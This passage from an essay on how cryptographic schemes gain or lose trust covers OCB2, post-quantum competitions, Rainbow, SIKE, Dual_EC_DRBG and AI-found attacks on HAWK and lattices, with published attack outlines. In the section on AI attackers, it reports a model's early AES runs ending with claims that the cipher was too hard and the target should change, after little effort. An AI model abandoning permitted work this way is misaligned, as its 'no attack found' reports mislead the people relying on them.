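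Jovanovic and Neves worked from the specification and did not test actual meters. The industry group behind the protocol acknowledged their findings in November 2014. Two other researchers, Kursawe and Peters, had independently found some of the same flaws in late 2013. The specification included the digest and a reference implementation, so secrecy was not the problem this time.

Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, called the protocol's cryptography "so bad as to be laughable" and repeated his maxim. By "amateur" he means someone without experience of breaking ciphers, paid or not, though one reader fairly objected that the designers were professionals because they had been paid. A better objection is that Jovanovic and Neves do not report whether the designers ever tried to break the digest. If they did not, the case is worse than what the maxim describes.

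### Does skill at breaking predict skill at design?

Zimmermann also recalls in his manual a conversation with Brian Snow, a senior NSA cryptographer, who said he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a lot of time cracking codes. When Zimmermann remarked that practically nobody in commercial cryptography met this standard, Snow agreed and said that this made the NSA's job much easier.

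Snow's rule should work for two reasons. People who have broken many ciphers know more ways for a cipher to fail, so their designs should start with a higher p. They should also miss fewer of the flaws in their own work, which lowers m. Schneier credited the strength of Twofish, a cipher he designed with colleagues, to more than 1,000 hours spent attacking simplified versions and variants of it. He thought that anyone could have created the design, but that the team could not have done the analysis without having broken many other algorithms first.

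Expert designers, however, have a mixed record. In his self-study course, Schneier has students try to break published ciphers, several of them designed by skilled cryptanalysts. One is MacGuffin, which Schneier designed with Matt Blaze, who defeated the Clipper chip's wiretap mechanism. Vincent Rijmen and Bart Preneel published an attack on MacGuffin in the same workshop proceedings as the design. Schneier tells students that many more attacks on it are unpublished.

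Lars Knudsen, who had attacked several ciphers, designed one with Kaisa Nyberg. They proved it secure against differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a difference between two plaintexts affects their ciphertexts. In 1997, Knudsen and Thomas Jakobsen broke the cipher with higher-order differentials, a version of the method that uses larger sets of related plaintexts. Other researchers then improved the attack.

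Other designs have succeeded. Rijmen later designed AES with Joan Daemen, who had also published attacks on ciphers, and nobody has broken the full Twofish.

None of this shows how often designers succeed. Schneier chose the ciphers in his course because cryptanalysts had published attacks on them, so the list is bound to be full of failures. Comparing experts with beginners is also hard, because cryptographers mostly examine designs by people they have heard of. A stranger's cipher may have no known attacks only because nobody has read it. Schneier admits in the memo that amateurs sometimes design strong ciphers.

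Experience of breaking ciphers probably helps a great deal, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that a designer's own cipher is sound. If an expert's designs are sound half the time, and the expert finds a flaw in half of the rest, then a cipher in which the expert finds no flaw has a 67% chance of being sound. That is far better than 5.2%, but one in three such ciphers is still flawed. According to the memo, every cipher needs years of analysis by others, whoever designed it.

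Another of Schneier's readers complained that hostility to home-made ciphers was an appeal to authority. This objection would be serious if cryptographers asked for credentials from people who present attacks, but they don't need to, because anyone competent can check whether an attack works. Credentials matter when someone reports looking for an attack and finding none, because the report's value depends on how likely they were to find one. They also help busy cryptographers decide what to read. The memo advises unknown designers to publish attacks on existing ciphers first, because most conferences will accept those from a stranger.

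### Whether a proof can replace the designer's word

A security proof seems to let a reader who has checked it trust a scheme regardless of who designed it or how hard the designer tried to break it. OCB2 is a good test of this idea because it had a respected designer and a published proof, and was included in an international standard.

AES encrypts only 16 bytes at a time, so encrypting a longer message requires a mode of operation, a recipe for applying the cipher block by block. OCB2 is a mode that also produces a tag to show that nobody has altered the message. Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, published it in 2004 with a proof by reduction that an attacker would need to see about 2^64 blocks to break OCB2 if the underlying cipher was secure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included OCB2 in a standard in 2009.

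*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, October 2018) showed how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption. The attack works however strong the underlying cipher is, and the algebra is short enough to follow in full.

Here E is the block cipher under the secret key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, so that combining a block with itself gives zero. OCB2 encrypts a nonce (a number that the sender uses only once) to get a secret value L. It then masks each call to E with a multiple of L. The multiplication follows special rules, under which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. OCB2 also uses a fixed block, c, to record that the last block of a message is full.

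1. Ask for the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is c and whose second block, M₂, can be anything. The resulting ciphertext blocks are C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ c) and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ c).
2. Send the recipient a one-block ciphertext, C₁ ⊕ c, with the same nonce and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂.
3. The recipient decrypts the block by combining it with E(2L ⊕ c), which gives 2L ⊕ c.
4. To check the tag, the recipient computes E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ c). This equals E(4L ⊕ c), which is M₂ ⊕ C₂, so the recipient accepts the forgery.

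An attacker who learns the decrypted block can also calculate L, which is enough to go on and forge any message at all.

*An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* (Minematsu, 2018) traced the error to the connection between two parts of the proof. OCB2 masks E in two ways. XEX applies a mask before and after the call to E, while XE applies it only before, which takes slightly less computation. OCB2 uses XE for the last block and the tag, and XEX for every other block.

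Rogaway had proved that the combination of XE and XEX was secure as long as an attacker never asked for a decryption under XE and never used both XE and XEX with the same nonce and position. He had also proved that OCB2 would be secure if an ideal cipher replaced the combination. Together, these results prove OCB2 secure only if it meets both conditions whatever an attacker sends it, and it does not. When the sender encrypts two blocks, OCB2 uses XEX for the first because it is not the last. When the recipient decrypts the one-block forgery, the first block is also the last, so OCB2 uses XE with the same nonce and position.

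The 2004 paper covered this step only briefly. Its definition of forgery made the error easier to miss, because it placed the recipient's check of the forged message after the end of the attack, so the proof left out the decryption that breaks the rule.

Inoue and Minematsu had been rereading the proof for educational purposes. They first tried to repair the gap because they believed the design was sound. By mid-November, two other cryptographers, Poettering and Iwata, had extended the attack to recover the contents of encrypted messages. Using XEX for the last block as well would have prevented all of these attacks with almost no loss of speed.

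So a scheme with a proof still needs outside examiners, but they now have to look for mistakes in the proof. The relevant m is the chance that readers miss such a mistake, and for 14 years they did, although several groups had published analyses of the OCB family. Minematsu concluded that the quality of proofs is important, but that active checking by third parties is even more so. The proof did help Inoue and Minematsu work out where to look. Without one, they would have had to find the attack by trial and error.

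Bernstein (2018), another cryptographer, called the story "terrifying" and noted that Rogaway had for years recommended a successor, OCB3, which seemed safe. But in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2023), Liénardy and Lafitte found that one step of its proof relies on the hidden assumption that a certain input to the cipher is never zero. A nonce shorter than six bits can make it zero. According to the theorem, an attacker with one forgery attempt should have an advantage of at most 2^−121, but Liénardy and Lafitte's forgery succeeds one time in eight when the nonce is empty.

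This problem is much less serious than the OCB2 break because most users use 12-byte nonces. The designers had mentioned in a footnote that nonce length would be restricted in practice. But the internet specification for OCB3 left out the restriction, and at least one widely used software library followed the specification and accepted empty nonces.

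## What surviving public attack shows

OCB2 was public for 14 years before anyone noticed that it was broken. AES has survived for 25 years, and most cryptographers trust it, but the extra years explain little of the difference. How strongly survival suggests that a scheme is secure depends on who tried to break it and what methods they used.

### The conditions of public scrutiny

Outside attack is strong evidence about a scheme when five conditions hold:

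1. The designers have published a complete specification and leave it alone, unlike Schneier's client, who kept repairing his cipher.
2. Some of the people who read it are able to break schemes of that kind.
3. Those people have a reason to try. Cryptanalysts have more targets than time, and they prefer schemes that many people use or soon will.
4. They have enough time, which usually means years.
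5. They can report an attack where users and other cryptanalysts will see it and check it.

TETRA's secret ciphers failed the first condition for almost three decades, and its published method of setting radios' clocks probably failed the third. OCB2 arguably failed the third too, because few people have a reason to recheck a respected author's proof.

### Ten examiners

The formula for one failed attack extends easily to several. Replace m, the chance that one examiner misses an existing attack, with M, the chance that all of them miss it. Suppose that ten examiners each miss an existing attack 70% of the time. If their misses are independent, then

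M = 0.7^10 ≈ 0.028.

A scheme that started with a 5% chance of being sound now has a chance of

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028) ≈ 65%.

If all ten learned the same methods and so miss exactly the same attacks, M is still 0.7, and the probability rises only to 7%, as it would after one examiner.

Real examiners fall somewhere in between. They make their own mistakes, but they also read the same papers, and some flaws may be invisible to everyone in the field. Suppose one flawed scheme in five has only invisible flaws, and each examiner independently has a 62.5% chance of missing the flaws in any of the others. Each examiner's overall miss rate is then still 70%.

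| Examiners | Chance that all miss an existing attack | Probability of soundness, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 7% |
| Ten with identical methods | 70% | 7% |
| Ten with a shared blind spot | 21% | 20% |
| Ten fully independent | 2.8% | 65% |

If examiners share a blind spot, adding more of the same kind soon stops helping. Even a million of them could not raise the probability above 21%. Adding one examiner from another field, who also misses 70% of attacks but has no particular blind spot, would raise it to about 27%.

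### What competitions add

Competitions are cryptography's main way of meeting all five conditions at once. NIST called for AES candidates in 1997 and accepted 15 the next year. Each team had to publish its design and had an interest in breaking the others' designs. Cryptanalysts found weaknesses in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the candidates to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael, by Daemen and Rijmen, in 2000.

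Bernstein writes in *Cryptographic competitions* that the contest is generally thought to have tremendously increased both understanding of block ciphers and confidence in some of them. NIST's later hash function competition, SHA-3, drew 64 submissions from 200 cryptographers.

There were also mistakes in the contests. During the AES process, NIST wrongly accepted that table lookups do not leak information through timing, and the researchers who opened up the TETRA radio used such a leak. In a paper on the risks of competitions, Bernstein (2024) argues that the SHA-3 rules required a uselessly high level of one kind of security, which made the winner slower and discouraged people from adopting it. He can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition, but found surprisingly little systematic research on the question.

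NIST's post-quantum contest offers something closer to a measurement. A large quantum computer could break most of today's public-key cryptography, in which people publish one key and keep a related one secret, so NIST asked for replacements. It accepted 69 submissions in December 2017. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many had since been broken. He considered a submission broken if its smallest proposed version was known to be easier to break than AES-128.

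Bernstein's (2023) summary lists 48% of the 69 submissions as broken by November 2023, including 25% of those that were unbroken at the end of the first round. These percentages imply that 21 submissions were broken during the first round, which lasted about a year, and 12 more in the nearly five years that followed. A scheme that had survived a year of open attack by specialists therefore still had at least a one-in-four chance of being broken.

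The submissions that NIST picked for the second round did worse, with 36% broken. NIST may have favoured efficient designs with thinner safety margins. Or attackers may have concentrated on the schemes still under consideration, in which case some of the discarded ones look secure only because people stopped attacking them. The percentages don't show which explanation is right. Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

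NIST has since opened a second contest, for more signature schemes. In December 2025, about a year into the second round, Yi-Kai Liu of NIST sent the contest's mailing list a *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, saying that NIST still wanted people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. The following February, Le (2026) announced in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* an attack that lowered the security of 8 of the 11 versions of the candidate SNOVA. Such an attack need not end a candidacy, and *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists SNOVA among the schemes that advanced that May. HAWK also advanced and remained a candidate for another eleven weeks.

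### Rainbow

Two candidates in the first post-quantum contest were broken unusually late. Rainbow, a 2005 signature scheme, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens of IBM Research published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022.

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations. The smallest version submitted for the second round had 64 equations in 96 unknowns, with every number drawn from a set of 16. To sign a message, the key's owner finds values for the unknowns that make the equations produce a particular output. This is very hard in general, but the owner knows a hidden structure in the equations that makes it easy.

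Write P(x) for the outputs that the equations give for input x. Part of the hidden structure is a 32-dimensional space O, on which P is always zero. Another part is a 32-dimensional space W of outputs. They are connected through

P′(x, y) = P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y),

which is linear in y once x is fixed. Whenever y is in O, P′(x, y) is in W. Beullens's simplest attack uses this connection:

1. Pick a random x. P′(x, y) now maps the 32 dimensions of O into the 32 dimensions of W, much like a random square matrix. About one time in 16, such a matrix sends some nonzero y to zero.
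2. Assume that this has happened and look for that y. The condition P′(x, y) = 0 gives 64 linear equations, which cut the 96 unknowns to about 32.
3. Since y is in O, it also satisfies P(y) = 0. That gives 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns, which a laptop can solve. If there is no solution, go back and pick another x.
4. Use y to find W, and then recover the rest of the key with older methods.

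The whole attack took 53 hours on average. Rainbow's designers had aimed to make this version as hard to break as AES-128. The attack was still impractical against larger versions, but it weakened them too, and NIST dropped Rainbow that July.

The attack uses mostly linear algebra, and Rainbow had been public for 17 years. Beullens had published a less damaging attack on it in 2020, so he already knew the scheme well. Other able people had studied Rainbow and missed the shortcut, which is an example of a high m.

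### SIKE

On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, to the fourth round of the contest. Castryck and Decru broke it later that month in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. SIKE is based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011.

In SIDH, two people, Alice and Bob, start from the same public elliptic curve. Each takes a secret route through a huge network of related curves and publishes the curve at the end. Each step is a map called an isogeny. In the smallest version of SIKE, Bob takes 137 steps with three choices at nearly every one, which makes about 2^217 routes. The best generic attack on this version needed very roughly 2^108 operations.

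Alice and Bob cannot reach a common secret from the end curves alone. Each also has to publish where their secret route sends two particular points on the starting curve. The attack depends on these extra points:

1. Guess Bob's first step.
2. Use the published points to glue two elliptic curves together into a two-dimensional object, a surface, and follow a chain of maps from it.
3. Look at the last surface in the chain. By a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, it splits back into two elliptic curves if the guess was right. After a wrong guess it almost never splits.
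4. Keep the right step and repeat the test for the next one.

SIKE therefore behaved like a combination lock that clicks whenever one digit is correct, so an attacker needed a few hundred tests to open it instead of 2^217. The starting curve also had an extra symmetry, which made the chain of maps in step 2 easy to construct.

The same weekend, an account called Doge Protocol (2022) came across the preprint and posted its running times to NIST's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The attack had broken the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes on a single processor core. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the larger versions. The program also solved a small challenge for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize. Other mathematicians soon improved the attack. In *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH*, Castryck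 credits several of them with a way to compute Bob's map directly, without guessing it step by step. The time for the smallest version dropped to about ten minutes.

Jao called the weakness "clearly a major blow" in *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour*. There had been some warning. Castryck and Decru's (2023) Eurocrypt slides list an earlier attack on lopsided versions of SIDH and another on people who reuse a key. Neither attack worked against SIKE as submitted, and it seemed safer with each year it survived.

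SIKE had a fixed specification, expert attackers, a prize and a public forum, and the original idea was eleven years old when the scheme was broken. But the attack relied on Kani's theorem, which came from an area of algebraic geometry that few of those experts used. Castryck and Decru have remarked that more mathematicians looking at the problem would have found the attack sooner. That is probably right if some of them knew about surfaces, but more specialists in elliptic curves would have had the same gap in their knowledge.

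The break did not solve the general problem of finding a route between two curves when nobody publishes extra points. SQIsign, another candidate in the signature contest, relies on that problem. In July 2026 the mathematician Benjamin Wesolowski published a faster generic algorithm for it. Keyfactor, a security company, advises people following SQIsign to watch for new parameters.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

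A scheme can stay in use even after outsiders find and publish a weakness in it. Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. Computers use such generators to create keys, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can often work out the keys.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of one coordinate of the point sQ, and it uses a coordinate of sP as the next secret number. Suppose that somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can take the output point, sQ, and calculate

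d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives the attacker the next secret number, which is enough to compute all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possible values.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this at an informal session of Crypto in August 2007. They could not calculate d, because finding it from P and Q is infeasible, and they did not accuse anyone of knowing it. But the points had come from the NSA, and whoever picked them could have chosen d first and derived one point from the other.

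NIST left the generator in its standard, and a widely used toolkit from RSA Security kept it as the default. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator, and in 2014 announced its removal. Meanwhile, somebody had broken into the code of the firewall maker Juniper Networks and replaced Q with a point of their own.

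Public scrutiny exposed the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year, but it could not make NIST or RSA Security act, and most users never heard about the result. A scheme's continued presence in a standard is therefore poor evidence that it has survived attack. Dual_EC_DRBG is also an awkward case for the definition of a break, because Shumow and Ferguson showed only that a person with one particular secret could predict the output. For a random number generator, that should have counted as a break, since nobody could rule out that someone had the secret.

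### Yilei Chen's withdrawn attack

Outsiders examine attacks as well as schemes. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Chen claimed that a quantum computer could efficiently solve certain cases of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that each contain a small random error.

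NIST was about to standardise two schemes, now called ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures), that are based on a version of LWE. Chen's algorithm did not cover the versions of LWE they use, but a correct result would have badly shaken confidence in both schemes. Nobody could test the algorithm by running it, because no quantum computer was nearly big enough.

Specialists read the paper line by line instead. On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently told Chen about an error in the ninth and last step. He added a note to the paper the same day, saying that he did not know how to fix the error and that the main claim no longer held.

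Readers took 14 years to find the mistake in OCB2's proof and eight days to find the one in Chen's paper. Chen's claim was alarming, so many experts dropped other work to check it, whereas OCB2's proof reached the conclusion people already expected. The failure of Chen's attack is little evidence that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are secure, since it was only one person's attack.

### AI systems as attackers

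Language models can now find attacks too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 28 July 2026, described the attack on seven-round AES and a more consequential one on HAWK, which had come through two rounds of expert review in the signature contest. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found the HAWK attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The employee in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management.

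HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a simple lattice, and the secret key removes the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could halve the number of security bits. Other researchers had already found one symmetry that broke HAWK's original hardness assumption. HAWK's designers amended the assumption, and van Gent and Pulles reported confidence in the new version. The model found a way to compute a usable symmetry from the public key.

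The estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, a deliberately small test version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38. Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026) reports that the attack took an average of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The full-size versions remained impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would have restored their strength. But HAWK's selling point was its small size, so its designers withdrew it. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, puts the withdrawal about 17 hours after the public announcement, though Anthropic had told the designers in June.

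Like the attack on SIKE, this one used tools that were already in the literature. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, stresses this point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). He thinks AI systems are well suited to searching patiently through known tools, and that there is plenty for them to find in public-key cryptography because too few people have analysed its hard problems.

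Attacks have also succeeded against schemes other than HAWK. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had AI agents produce candidate attacks, which he then reviewed himself. He reports that eight published constructions, including an electronic voting protocol, fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their claims. Anthropic also describes a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack needed 2^86 operations.

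A model's failure to find an attack is harder to interpret. Anthropic's first runs against AES ended with messages that the cipher was too hard and that the target should change. The model had made little attempt at an attack, and it made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. A report of "no attack found" from those runs would have been almost no evidence that AES was secure. Thousands of runs of one model are also far from independent because they share the same training, although they do vary. In the HAWK work, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible and another made it work.

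One advantage of using an AI system as an examiner is that researchers can measure how often it misses known attacks. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which Anthropic built with academics at three universities, contains 191 tasks, mostly on schemes from four NIST competitions. Five leading models solved a large majority of the easier tasks, which involve schemes with known practical breaks, but did far worse on the harder ones. The results give a rough idea of m, though they may overstate the models' ability, since a published attack is easier to find than a new one.

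Checking attacks has become the slow part of the work. Anyone could run the HAWK attack to see whether it recovered a key, and according to Qtonic Quantum, an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. The AES attack takes too much computation to run. The model produced it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right. Green expects the need for human checking to hold back all but the most devastating results.

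Anthropic's next announcement, on 30 November 2026, presented the same difficulty as Chen's paper because it also concerned a quantum attack on lattices. This time the company supplied proofs a computer could check. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that 132 main statements were verified this way, but readers still have to judge whether the formal statements match the papers.

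The attack targets structured lattices, whose regularities make schemes such as ML-KEM efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers, gives its running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. If the running time is n^(c log₂ n), it equals 2^(64c) at n = 256 and 2^(81c) at n = 512. Doubling n raises the exponent of 2 by only about 27%, whereas with earlier attacks that exponent would roughly double.

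None of this breaks the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards, which keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against their smallest versions, which makes it vastly worse than older attacks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use these schemes to do nothing for now. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever matter at the sizes used in practice.

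Anthropic also reported that its search found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice schemes. CIRG counts this, together with some supporting theorems, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic's July post had reported small gains against three other algorithms but had not listed the ones that resisted attack.

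## How attack papers earn acceptance, prizes and careers

Academic cryptographers who break someone else's scheme usually get a publication and, for the best attacks, a prize or a better job, but they seldom get paid for the break itself. Cryptographers like to say that their field honours its attackers, and we can roughly check that claim against its list of prizes.

### Counting the prize papers

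Of the 35 papers that won prizes at Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt from 2019 to 2023, 14 (40%) were attack papers. A paper counts as one if its abstract presents an attack on a scheme or a hardness assumption, or a better method of attack, as its main result. The figures come from the IACR's list of award-winning papers, which includes abstracts for most of the recent ones but has no entries for Asiacrypt in 2021 or 2023. They include early-career prizes and honourable mentions but exclude awards for old papers.

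| Year | Prize papers | Attack papers | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 1 | OCB2 |
| 2020 | 9 | 3 | Gimli; Chaskey and ChaCha; a Diffie–Hellman assumption |
| 2021 | 7 | 4 | Standards for encrypting short numbers; HFE signatures; schemes built on AES; blind signatures |
| 2022 | 7 | 2 | Rainbow; some lattice problems |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | SIDH (three papers); a family of random number generators |
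| Total | 35 | 14 | |

Three papers are hard to classify, and depending on how they are counted, the total is between 13 and 16, or 37% to 46%. The count of 14 includes a paper that is mainly a new description of how AES-128 expands its key, with attacks that follow from it. It leaves out a paper on a faster algorithm for lattice reduction, which cryptanalysts use against lattice schemes, because the abstract presents no attack. It also leaves out a 2019 paper on the cost of quantum attacks on SIKE, which concluded that SIKE was harder to attack than people had thought. Starting in 2020 instead of 2019 would give 13 of 29, or 45%.

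Attack papers won a similar share of the top prizes and the lesser ones, taking 7 of the 19 outright best-paper awards and 7 of the 16 early-career prizes and honourable mentions.

Later awards look similar, although the evidence is patchier. The winners the IACR announced at Crypto 2024 included a quantum factoring algorithm and STIR, a proof system. Judging by their titles, the three best papers of Crypto 2025 are not attacks, but that year's Eurocrypt prize went to a method for extracting neural networks. ALMASTY (2025), a research group in Paris, reports that four cryptographers won Asiacrypt's prize for practical work with an attack on pseudorandom correlation generators, which stretch short secrets into the long, related random strings that some joint computations need. Two of these seven papers are clearly attacks, or three if the factoring algorithm counts. They are only some of the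 prizes from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show a trend.

### Are attacks overrepresented?

A 40% share would be unremarkable if 40% of all accepted papers were attacks. An exact comparison would require classifying every accepted paper, but the headings in the proceedings give a rough idea. Eurocrypt 2025 accepted 123 of 602 submissions, and *Advances in Cryptology* (Fehr and Fouque, 2025) divides the accepted papers among eight volumes. The heading "Algorithms and Attacks" shares one volume with papers on secure computation. A volume holds about 15 papers, so fewer than one paper in eight appeared under that heading. Similarly, symmetric cryptanalysis shares one of the ten Crypto 2024 volumes with other work on symmetric ciphers, according to the publisher's description reproduced by Menrva Books.

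These headings miss attacks that the editors filed by subject. If the true share of attack papers were one in four, which is a generous estimate, committees picking 35 winners at random would choose 14 or more attacks about one time in 28. But the three papers on SIDH concern the same break. Counting them as one winner leaves 12 attacks among 33, and a random pick would include 12 or more about one time in ten. If the true share is closer to one in eight, luck is a very poor explanation for the number of attacks that won.

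So prize committees probably favour attacks somewhat, and they certainly don't look down on them. The count is weaker evidence of whether attacking is a good use of a researcher's time, because it includes only attacks that worked. Someone who spends a year on a cipher and finds nothing may have no paper to submit.

*Crypto 2015 Program Co-Chairs Report* (Gennaro and Robshaw, 2015) gives an acceptance rate of 28%, and the Eurocrypt 2025 figures work out at 20%. Neither figure shows whether attack papers are more or less likely to be accepted than design papers.

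Attacks also win prizes at the IACR's specialist meetings. Fast Software Encryption gave its 2018 prize to key-recovery attacks on the full version of Kravatte, a function for encryption and authentication. In 2020 it honoured a paper showing how to forge messages under a method recommended in an ISO standard. The hardware conference, CHES, gave prizes to attacks on smartcards in 2020 and on Tesla's keyless entry system in 2021. But none of the four new papers listed as winning prizes at the Theory of Cryptography Conference between 2018 and 2023 was an attack.

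### Attacks that others can check

A reviewer can often test an attack without trusting the attacker. The clearest case is a collision in a hash function. It may take years of computing to find, but anyone can check it by hashing two files.

In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang, then at Shandong University, and three colleagues announced collisions in MD5. Their first pair of messages did not collide under the real MD5 because the team had started the calculation from a value with its bytes in the wrong order. Other cryptographers found the error when they tested the messages, and the team produced a correct pair within about a day. Others could find the mistake and confirm the correction without understanding Wang's method, which she had not yet published.

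SHA-1 took longer to break. Its output is 160 bits, so a generic search finds a collision after about 2^80 hash computations. At Crypto 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed 2^69, which was still too many to run at the time. In February 2017, a team from Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, produced the first actual collision after about 2^63 computations, a result that can be checked by computing two hashes.

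ERCIM News reports that the 2017 team won the best-paper award at Crypto and a Pwnie Award, a prize that security professionals give at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. The 2005 paper won the IACR's test-of-time award 15 years later. Its reviewers could not check the attack by running it, so they had to study the mathematics.

Some attacks are short enough to check by hand. One of the Eurocrypt 2021 winners, *On the (in)security of ROS*, solved a problem that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr posed in 2001. The solution breaks several kinds of signature, including a form of blind signature, which lets a bank sign a digital coin without seeing it. To withdraw a coin, the customer sends the bank a number called the challenge, and the bank's reply completes the signature.

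A customer can combine replies from several withdrawals into a signature on an extra coin. The catch is that the same combination of challenges must equal a hash value, and that value changes unpredictably with the combination. The attack gets round this as follows, with all arithmetic modulo a prime of about 256 bits:

1. Open 256 withdrawals at once. For each withdrawal i, prepare two possible challenges, a_i and b_i, either of which would give a valid coin. Do not send them yet.
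2. Define f_i(c) = (c − a_i)/(b_i − a_i). This is 0 if the challenge c is a_i, and 1 if it is b_i.
3. Use the combination f_1 + 2f_2 + 4f_3 + … + 2^255 f_256. Depending on which challenges the customer sends, it can equal any number with up to 256 binary digits.
4. Calculate the hash value for this combination and write it in binary. Starting from the last digit, send a_i wherever the digit is 0 and b_i wherever it is 1. The combination now equals the hash value.

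The customer pays for 256 coins and leaves with 257. A reader who follows these steps can see that the attack works, and a bank can confirm it by counting coins.

But committees do not require an attack to be practical. Eight of the 14 abstracts describe the attack as practical against its target. One of the other six presents a distinguisher for the full Gimli permutation, a building block for ciphers and hash functions. The distinguisher needs about 2^64 operations, and the researchers could run only a version for 23 of the 24 rounds. Reviewers had to judge such results by reading the argument, as they would a security proof.

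The IACR has also begun to check the code behind papers of every kind. In the *EUROCRYPT 2026* artifact review, a committee ran authors' programs to see whether they produced the outputs needed to assess the published results. If a program needed special hardware, the committee asked only whether someone with that hardware could plausibly reproduce the results.

### A public claim to attack

Designers of published schemes have already said what their schemes should withstand, so attackers do not have to argue about what counts as success. In his abstract for the Rainbow attack, Ward Beullens names the parameters that the designers submitted to NIST and gives the average time needed to find the key. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, which won an award at Crypto 2019, combined the first forgery with the later attacks on secrecy. It targeted a published proof and an ISO standard. According to its abstract,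 ISO was already removing OCB2.

The conferences that publish schemes also publish attacks on them. Crypto 2022 accepted Orion, a system for proving that a computation is correct without revealing the data. Its designers revised it several times after people found ways to prove false statements. QUSAC's *3 Papers accepted at ASIACRYPT 2025* (2025) describes a paper by Thomas den Hollander and Daniel Slamanig showing that Orion was still unsound. ATHENE's *Accepted papers at Eurocrypt 2026* (2026) lists an attack by Andreas Brüggemann and Thomas Schneider on four protocols that let several parties jointly compute a result without sharing their data. The attack exploits a flaw in the checks meant to catch cheaters.

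Both titles mention a repair as well as a break, and the OCB2 paper also ends with repairs. A repair gives reviewers something constructive to accept, but it is not required. All four papers that won prizes at Eurocrypt 2023 were attacks, and three of them were on SIDH, which nobody has repaired in a way that keeps it small and fast.

The awards for the three SIDH attack papers suggest that being first can count for more than having the strongest result. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru won best paper, although their attack was provably efficient only when the attacker knew certain information about the starting curve, which SIKE made public. A second team independently found an attack that also worked on arbitrary starting curves, though more slowly. Damien Robert then gave an efficient attack for any starting curve, which ruled out the obvious repair of using a curve for which nobody had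 that information. His result was mathematically the strongest of the three, but he and the second team received honourable mentions. Castryck and Decru were first and also had working code, and either could explain the ranking.

An attack can win a prize even if no one has claimed that its target is secure. The 2025 Eurocrypt prize went to a paper by Nicholas Carlini, Adi Shamir and three others on stealing a neural network's weights, the internal numbers that its owner keeps secret while letting people submit inputs. An IACR (2024) notice of the paper compares this to recovering a cipher's key with chosen plaintexts. The attackers had to set the terms themselves, including that the thief sees only the network's final answer and not how confident it is. They could do this because there was an exact test of success, which was whether the copied weights reproduced the network.

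### Methods that outlive their targets

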